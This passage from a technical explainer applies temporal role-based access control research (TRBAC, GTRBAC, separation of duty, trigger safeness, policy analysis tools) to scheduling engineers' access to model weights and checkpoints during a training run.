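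A just-in-time system can apply most of these conditions without a formal model. Before it passes Ben's request to Chen, it can check the incident tracker to see whether the incident is open, and it can revoke the grant when the incident closes. It has the same problems with forged, stale and missing signals, though Chen may catch some of them.

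## Keeping incompatible duties and inherited permissions apart over time

The rota, the caps and the context conditions each limit one role at a time, so two grants can satisfy all of them and still be dangerous together. On Thursday 4 March, during a day shift, Ada uses IncidentDebugger to investigate a loss spike. The debugging session lets her change weights in memory, and the job saves the changed values in its next checkpoint, which she opens with CheckpointReader. Ada is off call the following week, so the company makes her a ReleaseApprover, and on Tuesday 9 March she approves the transfer of a checkpoint to an outside evaluator.

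Each grant was reasonable, since Ada needed the first to repair the run and an off-duty engineer is a sensible approver. But together they let the same person change the model and decide that it was fit to send to the evaluator. Nobody else had to review the change first, so a backdoor planted by Ada (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) or a mistake could have reached the evaluator unchecked.

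### Three forms of separation of duty

Separation of duty is the principle that no one person should be able to complete a sensitive task alone. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, gives an example from purchasing in which this principle fails. Bob orders goods, loses the permission to place orders and then receives the permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once.

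For conflicting roles, ordinary RBAC has a static rule that stops an administrator from assigning both to one user, and a dynamic rule that stops a user from activating both in one session. The dynamic rule does not help here because, as Li and colleagues point out, the user can close one session and open another. The static rule works while assignments are permanent. With timed assignments, Ada can hold both roles in turn without breaking it, because she loses IncidentDebugger before she gains ReleaseApprover.

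GTRBAC lets an administrator apply the static rule over a period, written (I, P, SSoD), with the same bounds and periodic expressions as the rota. Joshi and colleagues saw that such a rule could mean three different things. For a user u and conflicting roles r₁ and r₂, Joshi (2003), in *A Generalized Temporal Role Based Access Control Model for Developing Secure Systems*, defines them as follows:

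- weak: at every instant in Sol(I, P), if u is assigned to r₁, then u is not assigned to r₂ at that instant;
- strong: in each interval of P, if u is assigned to r₁ at any instant, then u is not assigned to r₂ at any instant of the same interval;
- extended strong: if u is assigned to r₁ at any instant in Sol(I, P), then u is not assigned to r₂ at any instant in Sol(I, P).

The strong form depends on the choice of interval. Weekly intervals should start at 08:00 on Monday, because the Sunday night shift runs into Monday morning. If weeks begin on Monday, the expression is all·Weeks + 9·Hours ▷ 168·Hours. The expression for fortnightly intervals is all·Fortnights + 9·Hours ▷ 336·Hours. The table applies each form to Ada and two of her colleagues.

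| Form | Ben debugs until 08:00 on 4 March and approves at 10:00 | Ada debugs on 4 March and approves on 9 March | Chen debugs on 14 March and approves on 15 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Strong, weekly | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Strong, fortnightly | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Extended strong | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The weak form lets Ben approve a release two hours after his night shift ends. The strong form always leaves a gap in protection where one interval meets the next. For example, Chen's last shift of the fortnight ends at 20:00 on Sunday, and a new interval starts twelve hours later, when Chen could take on the conflicting duty. Longer intervals make such gaps rarer but don't remove them.

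It is easy to choose the wrong interval. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a doctor may take either the day role or the night role on a given day, but not both. Their formula applies the strong form to the working days of each week, so if Dr Smith works a day shift on Monday, she cannot take a night shift for the rest of that working week. The formula does not cover weekends, so she could hold both roles then. For the training run, the intervals should cover every hour, or the constraint might not apply to a debugging session on a Saturday.

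The fortnightly strong form and the extended strong form both stop Ada, but only the extended strong form blocks all three engineers, and only until its bounds end. If the company reused the rota's bounds, the rule would lapse at 08:00 on 26 April, just as the finished model became ready for release, and Ada could become an approver that morning. The rule therefore needs an end date of ∞, or at least one after the expected release of the run's last checkpoint.

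All three forms also work only if the two roles are the only way to do the two jobs. If cluster administrators can change weights through some other role, a rule that covers only IncidentDebugger and ReleaseApprover does not affect them. Li and colleagues proved that checking whether a set of exclusive roles achieves the intended separation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case, but an administrator can check three roles by hand.

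### Running out of approvers

Under the extended strong form, none of the four engineers can ever be ReleaseApprover, because all of them hold IncidentDebugger at some point in the first fortnight. The company would need a fifth person to approve releases and a sixth to cover for absences. The weekly strong form lets the two off-duty engineers approve releases each week, but it also let Ada approve her own change.

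GTRBAC offers the same three forms for activation. Under the extended strong version, engineers lose the right to approve releases only if they use IncidentDebugger, not merely because they were on call. That helps for a while, but at the earlier rate of five incidents per engineer, all four would probably have used the role within about a month.

Simon and Zurko's *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (1997) describes permanently exclusive roles as too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both. It presents more flexible rules based on what a person has already done to a particular object. Under object-based separation, nobody may act on an object they have acted on before. Under history-based separation, a person may perform several steps of a task but not all of them on the same object. Both rules seem to let Ada approve any checkpoint she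 has not touched.

However, the job computes each checkpoint from the last, so a change on 4 March can affect every later checkpoint, including the finished model. Ada could safely approve only checkpoints from before her debugging session. For an engineer who has altered the weights, a rule about objects therefore has almost the same effect as the extended strong form. The rule is more useful for engineers who only read files. The company could keep more approvers by making most debugging sessions read-only.

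Rules about objects also need information that roles do not contain. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr point out that the standard RBAC model cannot express object-based separation, and they propose adding a history of what users have done. Joshi and colleagues suggest rephrasing this kind of separation as a rule that a user who has acquired a permission cannot acquire it again. Each checkpoint would then need its own permissions, and a job that saved one every five minutes would produce 16,128 checkpoints in eight weeks.

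### Inheriting permissions from a role with different hours

A role hierarchy lets a senior role use the permissions of the junior roles below it, so the administrator doesn't have to assign the same permissions twice. Problems arise when the senior and junior roles are enabled at different times. *Temporal Hierarchies and Inheritance Semantics for GTRBAC* (Joshi, Bertino and Ghafoor, 2002) distinguishes two cases. In a weakly restricted hierarchy, the senior role inherits permissions whenever it is enabled, while a strongly restricted hierarchy also requires the junior role to be enabled.

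Their example is a hospital where DayDoctor is enabled from 09:00 to 21:00 and NightDoctor from 21:00 to 09:00. PartTimeDoctor is senior to both, and is enabled from 07:00 to 10:00 and from 15:00 to 18:00. A part-time doctor inherits these permissions:

| Time | Weakly restricted | Strongly restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00–09:00 | Day and night | Night only |
| 09:00–10:00 | Day and night | Day only |
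| 15:00–18:00 | Day and night | Day only |

The strong restriction is the right choice if no doctor should have day and night permissions together. The weak one suits a senior security administrator who does maintenance from 20:00 to 23:00 and needs the permissions of two junior roles, one disabled at 17:00 and the other at 21:00.

Suppose the training company decides that nobody should read raw checkpoints at night and enables CheckpointReader only from 08:00 to 20:00. It also creates a senior role, OnCallLead, enabled from 07:00 to 21:00 so that a lead engineer can attend both handovers. Under a weak restriction, the lead can read checkpoints for an extra hour at each end of the day, or 112 hours over the run. More seriously, if a security manager disables CheckpointReader at 10:00 because of a suspected intrusion, anyone using OnCallLead can still read the weights. A strong restriction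 prevents both the extra hours and the access after CheckpointReader is disabled.

Even the strong restriction does not enforce the rota, because it depends on whether the roles are enabled. The rota keeps CheckpointReader enabled around the clock and limits when each engineer is assigned to it. If the company assigned Ada permanently to an OnCallLead role that was also always enabled, she would inherit read access for all 1,344 hours of the run instead of her 336. To prevent this, the company would also have to limit the hours of her assignment to OnCallLead.

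Inheritance can also let users bypass the caps on active time. Joshi and colleagues describe a software package with five licences, which an administrator enforces by letting at most five people activate the Programmer role at once. A software engineer whose senior role inherits the same permissions can run the package without activating Programmer, so more than five people may use it at once. Similarly, hours that Ada spends reading checkpoints through OnCallLead would not count towards her 20-hour limit on CheckpointReader.

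An activation-only hierarchy avoids this. The senior role inherits no permissions, but its members may activate the junior role, and the system counts their time in the usual way. This type of hierarchy is better for weights, but it can mislead an auditor. In one of the paper's examples, a GeneralDoctor role is never enabled, yet its members can activate DayDoctor or NightDoctor whenever those roles are enabled. An auditor who saw only that GeneralDoctor was disabled might conclude that its members had no access.

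Hierarchies can undermine separation of duty too. Joshi and colleagues show that a rule against assigning a user to two conflicting roles fails if the user belongs to a third role senior to one of them. If OnCallLead were senior to ReleaseApprover, Ada could hold IncidentDebugger and OnCallLead, and activate ReleaseApprover through OnCallLead. They therefore define a separate rule about which roles a user *can* activate, by assignment or through a hierarchy. They say the alternative, treating every role senior to ReleaseApprover as a conflict, would make hierarchies very difficult to design.

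The 2005 GTRBAC paper has 14 kinds of hierarchy, including five that depend on which roles are active. The 2003 paper on separation of duty lists 38 constraints, each with a weak, strong and extended strong form, which gives administrators 114 rules to choose from. Joshi argues that this variety makes policies easier to write, which may be true for a hospital with hundreds of staff. A company with three sensitive roles can avoid the problems of inheritance by placing no roles above CheckpointReader in the hierarchy and assigning the lead engineer directly to that role for the hours needed.

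### Checking a new grant against old ones

Commercial systems that issue temporary grants often include separation of duty, but usually in something like the weak form. Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management* explains how administrators can mark two access packages, or bundles of permissions, as incompatible. A user who has one cannot request the other until the first assignment is gone. Okta's *Separation of duties* describes a similar check against the requester's existing assignments.

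Expiring grants make this check less effective because shorter grants are less likely to overlap. If Ada had standing access to IncidentDebugger, the system would find it on 9 March and refuse to make her an approver. Her debugging grant expired on 4 March, so the system finds no conflict.

Li and colleagues suggest two remedies for Bob's case. The company can close every open task that involves a permission before taking that permission away from someone, or it can keep a history of each task and check it at every step. A training run is in effect one task that stays open for eight weeks, so only the history is practical. Before making Ada an approver, the system would search its log for any IncidentDebugger grant to her since the run began, and refuse if it found one. This takes one more database query, similar to the one that adds up her hours.

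The query can also be less restrictive than GTRBAC's rule. The extended strong form applies in both directions, so an engineer who had approved a release could not go on call afterwards. But an engineer who approves a transfer on 9 March and debugs the run on 16 March cannot change the copy that has already left, so the system needs to block only the opposite order. Each engineer can then approve transfers until they first change the weights.

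For this to work, the log has to keep expired grants for as long as the company might release a checkpoint from the run. It also has to link each person's accounts because, as Simon and Zurko stress, the aim is to separate people. Otherwise Ada could debug with an administrator account and approve with her ordinary one. The log must also include access granted outside the normal process. Microsoft provides a report of role assignments made outside its request system, for example when a top-level administrator assigned a user directly.

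If the company also wants to record what people did, it can use Simon and Zurko's design, a table indexed by person, action and object. Each entry is a single bit that shows whether that person has performed that action on that object. For four engineers, two actions (altering and approving) and 16,128 checkpoints, the table takes about 16 kilobytes. Filling it in correctly is the difficult part, because an alteration on 4 March must be recorded for every checkpoint that descends from it.

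A small team will sometimes have nobody left who can approve a release. For these cases, Microsoft recommends a separate package that combines the conflicting permissions, with an extra approval stage and a shorter expiry, so that reviewers can see who has both. If Ada were the only approver available on 9 March, the company could use such a package and have someone outside the on-call team examine her changes before releasing the checkpoint.

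## Resolving conflicts and checking the schedule before use

The company now has a rota, caps, triggers and administrators who can overrule them, so two instructions for the same role will sometimes take effect at the same instant. The result should not depend on which line of code runs first. TRBAC resolves these conflicts with priorities, and Bertino and colleagues also give a quick test for triggers with outcomes that priorities cannot settle.

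### Two instructions at the same instant

Every TRBAC event has a priority on a scale that the company defines. When one instruction would enable a role and another would disable it, the instruction with the higher priority blocks the other. If their priorities are equal, the disabling instruction blocks the enabling one. The system ignores blocked events, and the remaining ones determine which roles are enabled at the next instant.

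Suppose four events fall due at 08:00 on Monday 8 March, with priorities H (high) and VH (very high):

- H: enable CheckpointReader
- H: disable CheckpointReader
- VH: enable ReleaseApprover
- H: disable ReleaseApprover

CheckpointReader closes because of the tie, and ReleaseApprover opens because its enabling instruction has the higher priority.

Most access control models that allow denials give them precedence in the same way. This is the cautious choice for protecting weights, but it lets anyone who can issue a disabling instruction at the schedule's priority lock out the on-call engineer. The company should therefore give the rota a lower priority than the connector, which already ranks below the security manager. If the manager disables CheckpointReader at the same instant as another administrator enables it, both orders have top priority, and the manager's wins because it is a denial.

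GTRBAC has more kinds of events that can conflict. It resolves a conflict between assigning a user to a role and removing that user the same way as one between enabling and disabling a role. But a user's request to activate a role fails, regardless of priority, if the role is being disabled or the user's assignment is being removed at that instant.

Joshi and colleagues show that the order in which the system resolves these conflicts matters. Suppose that at 20:00 the system receives a VH instruction to enable CheckpointReader, an H instruction to disable it and Ben's request to activate it. If the system considered Ben's request first, the disabling instruction would cancel that request. The enabling instruction would then cancel the disabling one, and the system would have refused Ben because of an instruction that never took effect. GTRBAC therefore resolves conflicts between enabling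 and disabling instructions first, then considers activation requests, and applies the activation limits last.

If CheckpointReader allows two users at once and three people request it at the same time, the system must refuse one. GTRBAC leaves the selection rule to the administrator, who can base it on priority, for example. An activation request takes its priority from the user's assignment, so the company can put the on-call engineer ahead of an evaluator by giving the engineer's assignment a higher priority.

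A limit for one user can also conflict with the limit for the whole role. The user's own limit replaces the default for individual users, but the role's total still applies to everyone. Under the company's caps of 40 hours for the role and 20 for each engineer, an administrator could raise Ada's limit to 40. She could then send out twice as much data as before and leave her colleagues with no hours.

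### Triggers with no outcome, or with two

Conflicts involving triggers are harder to resolve, because the result can decide whether one of the conflicting events happens at all. In TRBAC, a trigger must fire if the events in its body happen, unless something blocks one of them at the same instant, in which case it must not fire.

No execution can satisfy both rules for the trigger

enable R → disable R

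when the schedule enables R at the lowest priority. If the trigger fires, the disabling instruction wins the tie and blocks the event that caused it, so the trigger should not have fired. If it doesn't fire, nothing blocks the enabling event, so it should have. The contradiction disappears if an administrator enables R at top priority, because the trigger's instruction is then too weak to block anything. A policy can therefore pass a manual test and fail when the schedule runs it.

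Nobody would write that trigger on purpose, but two administrators can produce the same effect with separate rules. One writes that a backup role opens whenever CheckpointReader opens. The other, worried about people reading half-copied files, writes that CheckpointReader closes whenever the backup role opens. Each rule is sensible, but together they make the opening of CheckpointReader cancel itself.

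Other triggers have too many outcomes. Suppose the company decides that nobody should be able to read checkpoints while somebody else is debugging, and adds two triggers:

enable IncidentDebugger → disable CheckpointReader

enable CheckpointReader → disable IncidentDebugger

If both roles are due to open at the same instant with the same low priority, there are two consistent results. Either the debugging role opens and its trigger keeps the reading role shut, or the reverse. Both triggers cannot fire, because each would block the event that set off the other. They cannot both stay idle either, because then both roles would open and set off the triggers. A real system would pick one result, perhaps according to the order in which the database runs its triggers, and an upgrade could change that order.

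### Finding the cycle

Bertino and colleagues detect such problems with a dependency graph whose nodes are the instructions that triggers can issue. Each trigger adds a positive edge from the event in its body to the instruction in its head, because the event helps to cause the instruction. It also adds a negative edge from the opposite of that event to the same instruction, because the opposite can prevent it.

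The company's four earlier triggers open and close CheckpointReader with the run, and IncidentDebugger with each incident. They give the graph four nodes but no edges, because no trigger changes the RunActive or IncidentOpen roles on which they depend. The two new triggers add these edges:

| Trigger | Positive edge | Negative edge |
|---|---|---|
| enable IncidentDebugger → disable CheckpointReader | From "enable IncidentDebugger" to "disable CheckpointReader" | From "disable IncidentDebugger" to "disable CheckpointReader" |
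| enable CheckpointReader → disable IncidentDebugger | From "enable CheckpointReader" to "disable IncidentDebugger" | From "disable CheckpointReader" to "disable IncidentDebugger" |

The negative edges form a cycle because disabling the debugging role can prevent the reading role from being disabled, and disabling the reading role can prevent the debugging role from being disabled. In TRBAC, a set of triggers is safe if no cycle in its graph contains a negative edge, so this set is unsafe.

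Joshi and colleagues recommend removing a trigger to break the cycle. If the company removes the second trigger, both remaining edges lead to "disable CheckpointReader" and none lead away from it. When both roles are due to open together, the debugging role now always opens and CheckpointReader stays closed. But the company loses half of its rule, because an administrator who reopens CheckpointReader during an incident will have both roles open.

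It also needs a way to reopen CheckpointReader after the incident. The trigger

disable IncidentDebugger, enabled RunActive → enable CheckpointReader

does this without creating a cycle. The condition on RunActive stops it from reopening the role after training has ended.

A program that implements this check should follow the paper's examples rather than the literal wording of its definition. Read literally, the definition draws edges only for body events that some trigger can cause, so it would miss the self-cancelling trigger above, where the schedule enables R. The examples include the negative edge.

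GTRBAC has a similar gap. Suppose an administrator wants to keep everyone else out while Ada reads, and writes

activate CheckpointReader for Ada → disable CheckpointReader

The disabling instruction blocks Ada's activation, so the trigger should not have fired. Joshi and colleagues argue that TRBAC's check carries over to GTRBAC because no trigger can activate a role for a user. But for the same reason, Ada's activation is not a node in the graph, so the check as printed finds nothing wrong. The program should add a negative edge here too. The administrator could avoid the problem by limiting the role to one activation at a time.

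### What the check guarantees and costs

Bertino and colleagues prove that if a set of triggers is safe, the system has exactly one possible execution for each combination of run-time requests and initially open roles. An administrator can therefore simulate the schedule in advance and trust the result, as long as the simulation includes the same sequence of requests.

The check divides the graph into groups of nodes that can all reach one another, and rejects the policy if a negative edge lies inside any group. This takes time proportional to at most the square of the number of rules. Every node is the head of some trigger, so a policy with 1,000 triggers has at most 1,000 nodes. The TRBAC prototype runs the check whenever an administrator adds or changes a trigger, and refuses changes that fail. Deleting a trigger cannot make a safe policy unsafe, so deletions need no check.

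The test is stricter than necessary. For instance, it rejects

enable R, enabled X, ¬enabled X → disable R

although X can never be both open and closed, so the trigger never fires. An exact test would accept it, but Bertino and colleagues state that deciding whether a consistent execution exists, or whether it is the only one, is NP-hard. They leave out the proof, which uses techniques from logic programming, but small triggers show why it is true.

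Two roles that shut each other act as a switch with two positions, and 30 such pairs have more than a billion combinations. Self-cancelling triggers can rule some of these out. If all the roles involved are due to open at once with the lowest priority, then

enable A, enable B, enable C, enable R → disable R

leaves no consistent execution in which A, B and C all open. With enough switches and triggers of this kind, an administrator could write out any instance of satisfiability, the standard NP-complete puzzle of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. A program that could always tell whether an execution exists would therefore solve every such puzzle.

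Delays need separate treatment. The definition of the graph describes triggers that act immediately. If a program also applied it to delayed ones, it would reject

enable IncidentDebugger → disable IncidentDebugger after 4·Hours

which simply gives the role an expiry time. The disabling instruction comes four hours too late to block the event that caused it, so the program can leave delayed triggers out of the graph.

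### Unambiguous but insecure

Bertino and colleagues warn in a footnote that "safeness" refers only to unambiguous behaviour. A schedule that opens CheckpointReader to every employee at every hour passes the check because it has no triggers. The theorem also covers requests from a dishonest administrator, so if the administrator assigns a friend to the role, the system's only possible response is to let the friend in.

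Security analysis asks whether a given person could ever obtain a given permission as administrators change the policy. Access control researchers call this the safety problem, which is different from safeness. *Automated Safety Analysis of Administrative Temporal Role-Based Access Control (ATRBAC) Policies* (Shahen, 2016) traces the need for this analysis to delegation. In a large organisation, one trusted administrator cannot make every change, so others receive limited powers to assign people to roles, and the combined effect of those powers is hard to foresee.

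The analysis takes the current policy, the rules for who may change it, and a question about whether a user can get a role. In Shahen's hospital example, a director may make a surgeon a consulting physician from 8 a.m. to noon, but only if the surgeon is not also a doctor in those hours. Bob is both a surgeon and a doctor, so a director cannot appoint him directly. But a director may also remove people from the doctor role for the same hours, so Alice, a director, can wait until the director role is open, remove Bob from the doctor role and then appoint him.

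The training company would have the same problem if shift leads could remove engineers from IncidentDebugger and could also make anyone outside that role a ReleaseApprover. A shift lead could get round the condition on approvers by removing an engineer from IncidentDebugger and then making that engineer a ReleaseApprover, even though each power looks harmless on its own.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman formalised the question in 1976 and showed that no algorithm can answer it for every access control system. Algorithms can answer it for role-based systems, but Jha and colleagues found it PSPACE-complete for ordinary RBAC, and Shahen proved the same for the temporal version. PSPACE problems are those a program can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, though it may need an enormous number of steps. Adding time limits therefore doesn't move the problem into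 a harder class, but no known method is fast for every large policy.

How hard a particular policy is depends mostly on the kinds of rules it contains. The test policies in Shahen's thesis fall into three groups:

| What the rules allow | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Assignments and removals, with conditions only on roles a person must have | Polynomial time |
| Assignments only, with conditions on roles a person must have or must lack | NP-complete |
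| Assignments and removals, with conditions on roles a person must have or must lack | PSPACE-complete |

If no rule requires a person to lack a role, having an extra role never stops them from getting another. A program can therefore keep granting every role the rules allow until nothing new appears, then check the result. If some rules do require lacking a role, the order of the steps matters. Removals also let an administrator undo earlier steps, which greatly increases the number of sequences to consider. The shift lead's two powers belong to the hardest group, but with only three roles, a person can solve the example by hand.

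### How the tools search, and how long they take

*Towards Formal Security Analysis of GTRBAC using Timed Automata* (Mondal, Sural and Atluri, 2009) represents a policy as a set of timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with a clock that determines when each transition is possible. Each role has an automaton with the states disabled, enabled and active, and each user and permission also has an automaton. Another automaton enables and disables the roles on schedule. The program Uppaal then explores every combination of states that the automata can reach.

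The number of states Uppaal has to examine grows very quickly as users and roles are added. With 12 users and 4 roles, it examined 19,914 states in under a second to answer one question. With 17 users and 5 roles, it needed 703,871 states and 84 seconds. Two more users raised this to about 11 million states and 36 minutes. Questions about whether something can happen at least once took a few hundredths of a second, because finding one example was enough.

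Those timings are for checking whether a role is ever closed during its opening hours. For weights, the company would care more about whether the role is ever open outside those hours, which the method can also express. A more serious limitation is that the automata representing users activate roles at times fixed in the model, whereas a thief would choose when to act. The method handles triggers, but it does not model administrators who change the policy.

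*Security Analysis for Temporal Role Based Access Control*, by Uzun, Atluri and colleagues, examines the changes administrators make. It simplifies TRBAC by dividing time into slots that repeat in a fixed cycle and by leaving out triggers. Administrative rules limit both when an administrator may use them and which slots the administrator can grant.

Uzun and colleagues offer two ways to search such a policy:

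- The rule-schedule method moves through time in stretches during which the same rules are usable, and passes every policy that administrators could have reached on to the next stretch. It can answer whether Ben could get a role by a certain date.
- The role-schedule method treats each slot as a separate policy without time limits, and uses an ordinary RBAC tool on each. It can answer whether Ben could ever get the role.

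The role-schedule method ignores the hours in which administrators may use the rules, because in a repeating schedule they can always wait. Suppose one rule is usable from hour 4 to hour 10 and grants a role required by a second rule, which is usable only from hour 1 to hour 3. An administrator can use the first rule on Monday and the second on Tuesday. The training run has only four fortnightly cycles, so the method could report a route that takes longer than the run lasts. That would be a false alarm, but ignoring the hours does not cause the method to miss routes.

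The tests used random policies with up to 900 roles, 900 rules and 900 time slots. For assigning users to roles, the rule-schedule method took at most about 12 seconds and the role-schedule method well under one second. When administrators could also rearrange the role hierarchy, the rule-schedule method took about 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) in the largest cases, while the role-schedule method took a few seconds. Random rules probably make the problem look easier than it is, because randomly chosen conditions are hard to satisfy together, so few rules can ever take effect.

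Shahen's program, Mohawk+T, translates a temporal policy into an ordinary one by creating a separate role for each combination of role and time interval. With 28 shifts in a fortnight, the company's three roles would become 84. Mohawk+T then passes the translated policy to Mohawk, an existing RBAC analysis tool, which searches for a sequence of changes that gives the user the role.

No tool did best in every comparison. On random policies from the generator that Uzun and colleagues used, the older tools finished in under a second and Mohawk+T took several seconds. Shahen found that almost all of these policies were secure because of the way the generator built them. Mohawk+T did much better on very large policies. None of the older tools could handle more than 20,000 roles and 80,000 rules, even for the easiest kind of rules. Another tool, ASASPTIME, was faster on a set of hospital and university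 policies in which the administrators' own roles mattered.

Role hierarchies also complicate the analysis, because a user can reach a permission through a senior role. Ranise, Truong and Viganò (2018) define three methods for rewriting a policy with a fixed temporal hierarchy as one without a hierarchy. An existing tool can then analyse the rewritten policy, and the answers stay the same. One of the three methods performed better than the others in their experiments. The company doesn't need this step if it places no roles above CheckpointReader.

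A schedule can also be too restrictive for the work. *Security Constraints in Temporal Role-Based Access-Controlled Workflows* (Combi, Viganò and Zavatteri, 2015) checks whether people can finish a sequence of tasks while the necessary roles are open, even if the tasks' durations are unpredictable. Suppose a safety evaluation takes between 6 and 14 hours and somebody must approve the transfer within two hours of its end. ReleaseApprover is open from 08:00 to 20:00. An evaluation that starts at 09:00 might end at 23:00, nine hours before anyone can approve the transfer. One that starts between midnight and 05:00 will always end in time for approval. To keep the analysis simple, Combi and colleagues exclude triggers, conflicting events and run-time requests, so it would not cover a night when the security manager closes the role.

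The timed automata cover triggers but not administrators' changes, and the tools for administrators' changes don't cover triggers. A company that relies on both triggers and administrators' changes would have to run separate analyses and work out by hand how the two might interact.

### Checking a list of expiring grants

A list of independent grants needs much less checking. Each grant is one row in a table. No row can create, cancel or delay another, so the order of rows doesn't matter, a new row can only add access, and no dependency graph is needed. To see who can read checkpoints at 03:00 on 9 March, an auditor selects the checkpoint grants that start by then and end later. Two grants overlap exactly when each starts before the other ends, so one more query finds any engineer with two conflicting roles at the same time.

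The company can add denials and keep the check this simple, provided that a denial always overrides a grant. The query must then also confirm that no denial covers the user at that time. If there are no triggers, the rota's timed assignments are almost as easy to check, since the query only needs to find the hours that the assignment, the role and the permission have in common.

Who might get a grant tomorrow depends on who may request access, who may approve it, and who can edit the lists of requesters and approvers. If only two security managers can edit the lists, the auditor can read them and note that the managers could add anyone. If approvers can add requesters, or team leads can appoint approvers, the auditor has to trace who can appoint whom. A short program can do this. It starts with the people who have each power now, adds everyone they could appoint, and repeats until it finds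 no one new. This works as long as no rule requires a person to lack a role or a grant.

The rule that engineers who have changed the weights can't approve releases is a condition on what a person lacks. If somebody can also delete entries from the log of past grants, the company has both removals and conditions of this kind, which is the hardest combination to check in general. But four engineers and three roles allow only 4,096 sets of assignments per shift, or fewer than 115,000 across 28 shifts, and a laptop can search all of them.

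The people who may request access are often listed as a group in the company's staff directory, and managers or a personnel system may update that group for unrelated reasons. The auditor has to include everyone who can edit the group, even if they have never appeared in the access system.

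## Enforcing the schedule in working systems

Once the schedule has passed its checks, software has to enable and disable roles on time and cut off anyone whose access has ended. Prototypes of the temporal models could follow complicated schedules. Today's commercial products mostly issue single grants, but they handle approvals and logging much better than the prototypes did.

### The TRBAC prototype

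Bertino and colleagues built their system on top of Oracle, a commercial database. It has four tables:

- Enabled Roles lists the roles that are open now and who may activate each one.
- Deferred Actions lists instructions for later, with their times and priorities. For a repeating instruction it gives the first occurrence and the interval between occurrences.
- Actions holds the instructions that are due now, before the system has settled any conflicts between them.
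- Events records every opening, closing and individual exception.

Triggers have no table of their own. One module checks each new trigger for safeness, and another translates it into an Oracle trigger, code that the database runs whenever a row enters the Events table. Two more modules receive scheduled events and run-time requests. A daemon, a program that runs permanently in the background, activates when a deferred instruction is due. The last module resolves conflicts and updates Enabled Roles.

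Suppose the connector sends a request to enable RunActive at 08:00 on 1 March. The request goes into Actions, the system finds no conflicts, and RunActive enters Enabled Roles. Enabling the role also adds a row to Events, which fires the trigger that enables CheckpointReader through the same steps. When an incident opens, its trigger adds an instruction to Deferred Actions to disable IncidentDebugger, and the daemon carries it out four hours later.

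An entry in Enabled Roles has no expiry time, so the design depends on the daemon to remove it. If the daemon is down at 20:00, ReleaseApprover stays enabled. A time-bound grant is safer in this respect because it has its own end time.

Oracle then gave programmers no way to set the order in which triggers ran, and the order can change the result. Bertino and colleagues give the example

enable R1 → enable R2

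enable R0 → disable R1

If low-priority requests to open R0 and R1 arrive together, the second trigger blocks R1 from opening. The first trigger should then never fire, and only R0 should open. But if Oracle runs the first trigger before the second, R2 opens as well.

The prototype therefore requires all triggers to have the same priority. A trigger that acts immediately may only change a role's state, and its conditions must include that the role is open if the trigger closes it, or closed if the trigger opens it.

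The restriction makes the order irrelevant, but it weakens some policies. The company's rule against reading checkpoints during debugging becomes

enable IncidentDebugger, enabled CheckpointReader → disable CheckpointReader

Suppose the connector restarts after a crash and reports at the same instant that the run is active and an incident is open. Under the full TRBAC rules, the instructions to open and close CheckpointReader have equal priority, and closing takes precedence. In the restricted version, the trigger that closes CheckpointReader does not fire because the role was still closed when the instant began, so both roles open, which the rule was meant to prevent.

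Bertino and colleagues point out that a database with ordered triggers could support the full language, since a program can quickly work out a correct order from the dependency graph. Oracle added trigger ordering in 2007, so a new version would not need the restriction.

### Keeping track of GTRBAC's state

GTRBAC has more to remember, because it counts activations and active hours. Joshi and colleagues give an algorithm, ComputeST, that keeps a record for each role and for each user assigned to it. At every tick of the clock, it takes the events that survived conflict resolution and updates the records in six steps:

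1. Apply changes to assignments, and end activations that a user or trigger has ended.
2. Close the roles that are due to close.
3. Remove limits that no longer apply.
4. Set the counters for newly opened roles.
5. Process new activations and subtract them from the remaining allowances.
6. Subtract one tick from the remaining active time.

Closings come before step 6 because they also affect open sessions. The algorithm must identify the users who have lost a role before it can check which of them are still using it.

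The time for each update grows in proportion to

n_R × (n_U + n_P + n_S)

where n_R is the number of roles, n_U users, n_P permissions and n_S the maximum number of sessions. For the example run, with three roles and perhaps 25 users, permissions and sessions in total, this product is 75. A company with 1,000 roles, 10,000 users, 5,000 permissions and 20,000 sessions would get 35 million. A computer can easily do that once a minute, but doing it every second could keep a processor busy. A program that updated only the records that had changed would avoid most of the work.

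### Policies as XML documents

Bhatti and colleagues implemented X-GTRBAC as a Java program that reads its policy from nine kinds of XML document. Five describe users, roles, permissions, the assignment of users to roles and the assignment of permissions to roles. The other four define the types of credential a user can hold, separation-of-duty rules, time constraints and triggers.

When an administrator loads a policy, the program checks that every user, role and permission mentioned in an assignment exists, so a misspelt role name causes an error on loading rather than a missing permission at 02:10. It then checks the assignments against the separation-of-duty rules and the limits on how many users a role can have.

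Role assignments can depend on a user's credentials. In the test case, which used an invented manufacturer, the program rejected Smith's assignment as purchase manager because Smith did not work in the Midwest region. The training company could similarly require a current security clearance for the CheckpointReader role.

The published language cannot express the on-call rota because its smallest calendar unit is a day. The company would have to add hours to the language before it could write a shift that starts at 08:00. The published constraints also include no equivalent of GTRBAC's limit on total active time. The program does log the time, duration and network domain of each session, so a separate script could total the hours from that log.

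### Testing whether access really ends

Software can fail to enforce a policy even when the policy is correct. *Conformance Testing of Temporal Role Based Access Control Systems* (Masood, Ghafoor and Mathur, 2006) describes how to generate tests for a system meant to enforce a given policy. It identifies three kinds of timing fault. In the first, access lasts longer than the policy allows, and in the second, it starts late or ends early. The third involves role hierarchies, for example when a user loses a senior role but keeps using a junior role that came with it.

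Their method models the policy as a set of timed automata and represents each time limit as two events, one when a clock is set and one when it expires. It then generates sequences of requests that cover every transition in the model and uses an integer program to choose the time of each request. In their worked example, the policy gives a user a role for three time units. The test assigns the role at time 0.2 and checks that the system removes it at 3.2. A faulty version that allows four units fails the test because it still shows the assignment at 3.2.

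Masood and colleagues argue that these tests find every fault of the kinds the researchers list, as long as the tester can see the system's true state and has estimated the number of states correctly. They assume that only the system ends assignments, so the guarantee doesn't cover a security manager's emergency revocation. Their definition of a policy includes durations but not recurring windows or triggers.

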